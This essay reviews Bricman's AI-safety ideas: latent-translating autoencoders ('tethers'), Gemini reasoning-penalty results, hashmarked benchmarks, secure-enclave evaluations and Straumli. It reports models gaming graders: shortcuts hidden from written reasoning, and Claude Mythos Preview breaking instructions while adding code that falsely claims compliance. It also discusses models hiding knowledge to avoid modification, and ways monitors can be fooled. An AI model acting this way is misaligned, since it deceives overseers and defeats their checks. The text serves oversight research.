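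Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for secret codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the information didn't depend much on exact wording. This is good evidence against codes hidden in word order or punctuation. It wouldn't rule out Bricman's colour swap, because a description of a blue flower still describes a blue flower after it is translated.

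A later experiment comes close to the counterexample he wanted. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), researchers in MATS, an alignment training programme, trained pairs of translators for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One pair started from Claude's normal guesses and another from guesses that Claude had made deliberately implausible. The two pairs ended with almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68, but another Claude model judged only 7.6% of the first pair's claims and 0.7% of the second's plausible. The translators' readable English carried much of the information in the latents, even though nearly all its claims about them were probably wrong.

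The researchers suspect that a few correct details accounted for most of the score. Even the implausible guesses usually included the correct last word of the text, and translators trained only on the paragraph about the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. This makes average error a seriously flawed measure of adequacy for oversight. An agent's intention to deceive someone might account for very little of the variance, so a translation could omit it and still score well.

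More encouragingly, when the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every initial guess, reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. So training can remove irrelevant material, even if it doesn't make the rest true. Larger models may also do better. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's general theme were plausible, compared with 24% of claims about specific details.

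Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried writing edited descriptions back into a model. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the verbalizer's description suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to suggest "mouse", reconstructed latents from both versions and added the difference to the model's own latents. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Replacing the latents outright, which is closer to Bricman's overwriting, didn't work on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on the older Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

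None of these experiments tests a full tether, because the researchers trained only the translators and left the model's latents unchanged. Training the agent as well might improve the translations, but it would also give the agent an incentive to develop a code.

The bottleneck is another gap, because each description covers one layer at one token, while a language model spreads information over many layers and tokens. In a test on a model with a hidden objective, translators for a layer near the middle picked up the concept behind its behaviour, but translators for a later layer didn't. At 500 tokens per description, describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens of commentary for a single layer, so Bricman was right to worry about length.

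### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it without translators. But this text may leave out things that affect the answer. Bricman made a similar point about model outputs in 2022. In Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of gaming, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

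Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

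A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning became. Suppose there were initially 1,000 shortcuts, and the total rose by 26%, as the signs of them did. Unmentioned shortcuts would rise from 112 to about 459, while openly discussed ones would fall only from 888 to about 801. Someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

The result is only indirect evidence about tethers. A tether rewards translations that preserve information and doesn't specifically penalise thoughts about cheating. It also reads latents, which can contain information missing from the written reasoning. In one case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a reusable piece of code) against instructions and added a line of code stating that it had not. Its visible output contained no reasoning about a grader, but the line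 was a way to mislead a grader according to descriptions of its latents.

But the fluency penalty favours translations that resemble ordinary human text, so the agent may be penalised more for unusual thoughts than for common ones. Bricman also hoped to use translated thoughts to detect and correct problems automatically, and suggested that inference engines could help. If engineers used the resulting scores in training, the agent would again get more reward by keeping bad thoughts out of the text. The adequacy penalty would discourage this, but the Qwen experiment suggests that the effect might be weak.

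## Hashmarks, Straumli and Noema Research

Developers need to find out what a model knows, and they usually do this with a benchmark, a public file of questions and correct answers. Anyone can run a model on the questions and count how many it gets right, so results are easy to compare. But as Bricman (2023) wrote in *Hashmarks*, a benchmark on biological weapons would amount to a public "FAQ" on the subject.

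Regulators who misjudge a model's knowledge may leave a dangerous model unrestricted or block a useful one. Developers could test their models privately, but Bricman worried that requiring this would slow development and erode trust. He wanted an open test that would let people check what they already knew without teaching them anything new.

### How a hashmark works

Bricman borrowed his solution from password security. A well-run website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is a string of characters that a cryptographic hash function computes from an input. The same input always gives the same hash, but working backwards from the hash to the input is practically impossible. When the user logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the two hashes. Bricman had already suggested comparing hashes to detect tampering with an ideological inference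 engine. A hashmark hashes the correct answer instead of a password.

Take a harmless question: "Which sulphur compound gives grapefruit its characteristic smell?" One name for the answer is grapefruit mercaptan. The protocol has four steps:

1. Experts write questions and answers, hash the answers, and send the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions without the hashes. The experts answer the ones they are confident about, leave the rest blank, and return hashes of their answers.
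3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashes. A developer can then ask a model about grapefruit, hash its answer and look for a match.

The auditor can therefore check the quality of the questions without reading the answers. If H is the hash function, q the question and a the experts' answer, the published hash is H(q, a). A model's answer a′ is correct if H(q, a′) = H(q, a).

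Putting the question into the hash is a form of salting, which means adding extra text to an input before hashing it. The salt forces an attacker to hash a list of flavour compounds again for each question about flavours, rather than hashing it once and using the results to look up every answer.

The answers need to be "obscure, yet unambiguous". Grapefruit mercaptan is also called 1-p-menthene-8-thiol, and the two names have different hashes. If the experts used different names, the auditor would see a disagreement and discard a good question. A model that gave a different name from the experts would get no credit. Each question must therefore specify the exact form of the answer. Bricman suggested standard chemical names or SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. But SMILES needs a further rule, because CCO and OCC both stand for ethanol.

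Obscurity matters because anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. A yes-or-no question takes at most two guesses. One commenter on the paper expected questions that meet both conditions to be rare. Such questions also cover only part of what makes a model dangerous. A hashmark can test whether a model knows the name of a compound, but not whether it can work out why an experiment failed.

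### The cost of guessing

Bricman proposed slow hashing to make guessing harder. It uses a function designed to need a lot of computation or memory. His suggested settings for one such function, argon2id, allow about one hash per minute on one core of an ordinary processor. They also require 100 MiB of memory, which makes it harder to run many guesses at once on specialised chips. The rate is only approximate, because the paper gives it for 128 passes through the function, while the version of *Hashmarks* that Bricman posted on the Effective Altruism Forum gives it for 32, which should take about a quarter as long.

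At one hash per minute, working through an entire list of guesses would take:

| Guesses per question | One question | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000, such as a long list of flavour compounds | 6.9 core-days | 19 core-years |
| 100, chosen by a model | 1 hour 40 minutes on one core | 69 core-days |
| 5, chosen by a better model | 5 minutes on one core | 3.5 core-days |

A core-day is one core working for one day, and an attacker can use many cores at once. When the same commenter called millions of hashes "quite tractable", Bricman replied that a million would take one core a couple of years. That's correct, but 1,000 rented cores could do it in about 17 hours.

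An attacker who tries a model's guesses in order needs 60 hashes if the model ranks the correct answer 60th. Better models will tend to rank it higher, making the hashmark easier to crack. Slower hashing would help, but it would also slow down honest testers. Checking one answer to each of 1,000 questions already takes a core about 17 hours, and hashing 100 times more slowly would raise that to 69 days. The auditor also cannot slow down the hashes in a file that people have already downloaded. A hashmark that is safe when it is released may therefore be easy to crack a few years later.

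Bricman recognised this weakness and had no defence beyond salting and slow hashing. He argued that a hashmark only has to make cracking less attractive than other ways of getting the information. He also argued that a model with the right answer among its first 100 guesses already has some of the knowledge. He suggested that one could perhaps define knowledge by how efficiently a system narrows down the possibilities.

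This isn't very reassuring about safety, though it may be a good definition of knowledge. Someone with 100 plausible candidates could use the hashmark to find the right one in under two hours, when they might otherwise have to test them in a laboratory. Bricman granted that such confirmation would be valuable to bad actors. He considered protocols that reveal only the total score, but an attacker could change one answer and see whether the total changed.

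He was less worried that someone would use a hashmark to train a dangerous model. Each answer is either right or wrong, with no partial credit, and checking it is slow, so a hashmark provides little feedback for training.

### Dishonest answers and revealing questions

Bricman also acknowledged in the paper that a hashmark cannot make a model answer honestly. A model that knows about grapefruit mercaptan might still name another compound, because its training rewarded answers that people liked or because it expects developers to modify it if they discover what it knows. Bricman thought that adjusting the model's internal activity might help when the cause was a habit of giving answers people liked, but he expected this to become less effective as a model developed a deliberate strategy. A low score is therefore weak evidence of ignorance, while a high score is much better evidence of knowledge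 unless someone has cracked the hashmark and the answers have entered the training data.

Developers could also falsely report a low score to avoid regulation or a perfect one to impress investors, and outsiders could not check the score from the published file. Bricman concluded that hashmarks were useful only to people who sincerely wanted to understand models they could already access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that third parties should verify developers' safety claims using deep, secure access to their systems. An auditor with that access could run a hashmark and report the true score, but could also use a secret test without publishing anything that needed hashing.

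The questions can do harm even if nobody cracks the answers, because they show which topics experts consider dangerous. Bricman cited al-Qaeda, which took up biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly said they were easy to make. Hiding the answers might also make people more curious about them. He suggested mixing in many less sensitive questions to waste attackers' effort.

But false leads make the score harder to interpret. Suppose ten of a hashmark's 100 questions are high-stakes. A model could score 90% and miss all ten, or score 10% by getting only those ten right. Bricman called both cases extremely unlikely. The chance of the first would be about one in 17 trillion if a model's ten mistakes fell at random, but mistakes don't. The high-stakes questions may well be the hardest, and a developer may have removed the relevant material from the training data, so a score of 90%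 with none of them right is more plausible than that. Publishing a separate score for the high-stakes questions would fix this, but it would also reveal to attackers which ones they were.

Nathan Helm-Burger, who was writing sensitive tests himself, made a stronger objection in the comments. He thought the biggest problem was that the questions themselves contain too much dangerous information, and that some would be unsafe to publish among any plausible number of distractors. Bricman had considered encrypting later questions so that only someone who had answered the earlier ones could read them. This would protect most of the questions, but the first batch would still be public and attract all the attention.

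It is hard to say how serious these problems are in practice, because *Hashmarks* proposes a protocol and reports no results from any model. It also doesn't describe a trial with experts, so it doesn't show how many questions would pass the auditor's filter. In the forum version, Bricman called it an "idea paper" and said he might circulate a few trial hashmarks in the following weeks.

### Keeping the questions secret too

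Helm-Burger suggested an escrow organisation that both sides trust. The developer would send it a model, and the evaluators would send it their questions. The organisation would run the test, report the score and provably delete everything else. Bricman liked the idea but pointed out that moving a huge model to someone else's computers would be difficult. Helm-Burger then imagined an inspector who would set up the test inside the developer's own data centre.

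Hardware can now do part of that inspector's job. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that runs in a secure enclave, a computing environment whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The enclave produces a signed hash of the software it is running, which both sides compare with the hash they expect before sending anything. The developer then uploads the model, the evaluators upload their questions, and the enclave runs the test only after both have approved the code. Either side can redact secret parts of its code if those parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.

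Evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in this way in a pilot that Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August. The questions came from an unused reserve belonging to MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation, and covered subjects such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, decrypted the model's outputs and judged them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. The paper describes how the tests ran but doesn't include the model's results.

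This approach avoids several of the hashmark's problems. The questions stay secret, so they don't attract attention and attackers can't try to guess the answers. People can judge the answers, so a question can ask for an explanation or a plan, and a model that writes "1-p-menthene-8-thiol" gets credit. Misreporting is harder because the evaluators receive the result themselves. But a model can still hide what it knows, and the test needs the developer's cooperation. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now cause more delay than the computing, whereas anyone with access to a model can download a hashmark and run it the same day.

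The pilot also required more trust than the full design does. AVERI knowingly accepted that Gemini relied on proprietary code the evaluators could not fully inspect. Google's own services helped verify the enclave's signed hash. The design assumes that the cloud provider will not collude with the chip manufacturer, but in the pilot Google was both the cloud provider and the developer of the model being tested. The pilot was still a large advance on a 2024 trial in which OpenMined, the privacy organisation that supplied the software, ran the old model GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset.

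Two other recent methods are closer to Bricman's in some respects. *CapBencher* lets people publish a benchmark without fully disclosing the correct answers. For example, they can ask for 3 times 6, tell the model to add or subtract 1 at random, and publish only 19 as the answer. A model that hasn't trained on the published answers can then score no more than about 50% on average, so a much higher score suggests that it has. This catches cheating on ordinary subjects, which a hashmark can't do once its answers have leaked. It would be a poor choice for dangerous subjects, since anyone who sees 19 knows that the true answer is 18 or 20.

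*P4Bench*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, applies zero-knowledge proofs to mathematics benchmarks so that the public doesn't have to trust the organiser about the results. These proofs show that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing the secret data used in it. In 2023, Bricman had speculated that such proofs might one day let developers prove their hashmark scores, but noted that the tools were at an early stage.

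There is little sign that hashmarks influenced this later work. Trask and colleagues don't cite the paper, even though they tackle a closely related problem. The clearest evidence that anyone has used the protocol comes from Bricman's own company.

### Straumli and Noema Research

Straumli offered to test AI models for the companies building them. *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* quotes its slogan, "Ship safe AI faster through managed auditing". The company advertised a comprehensive set of tests for teams of any size. These marketing claims don't show how many audits it carried out or what they found.

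Straumli's research aims are clearer. *Towards AI Safety Infrastructure*, the outline of a talk, lists five tools that would help developers, auditors and regulators cooperate. Hashmarking was the only one with a paper, and Straumli said it was already using it in practice, but gave no details. The other four were ideas:

- The Responsible Pioneer Protocol would tell an AI company whether any competitor was, for example, more than 10% ahead on some measure, without revealing anyone's score.
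- Neural Certificate Authorities would issue signed, tamper-evident certificates of test results. Other auditors could combine them to reach further conclusions about a model.
- Latent Differential Privacy would help people contribute personal data to a model's training without exposing it, by combining embeddings with a technique that adds noise to data.
- The Cognitive Kill Switch would make a public model's safety training hard to remove. Tampering would push some of the model's internal activity to zero, which would leave further training with almost nothing to adjust.

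The Responsible Pioneer Protocol rests on the hope that companies will be more cautious if they know that nobody is far ahead. If three companies scored 60, 62 and 65, each would learn that no competitor was more than 10% ahead. If the third scored 70, the other two would learn that they were behind, and they might speed up. The protocol would also need companies to report their scores honestly, which hashmarks can't guarantee.

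Even less is documented about Noema Research. A July 2024 bookmark (klotz, 2024) describes its program Pinboard, a command-line tool that helps programmers keep track of files and terminal references and choose which parts of a project an AI assistant sees. Pinboard resembles Bricman's early note-taking software more than his alignment proposals. Its code is in the same public account as Straumli's landing page, so Noema Research may be Straumli under a new name. It is unclear whether either is still active.
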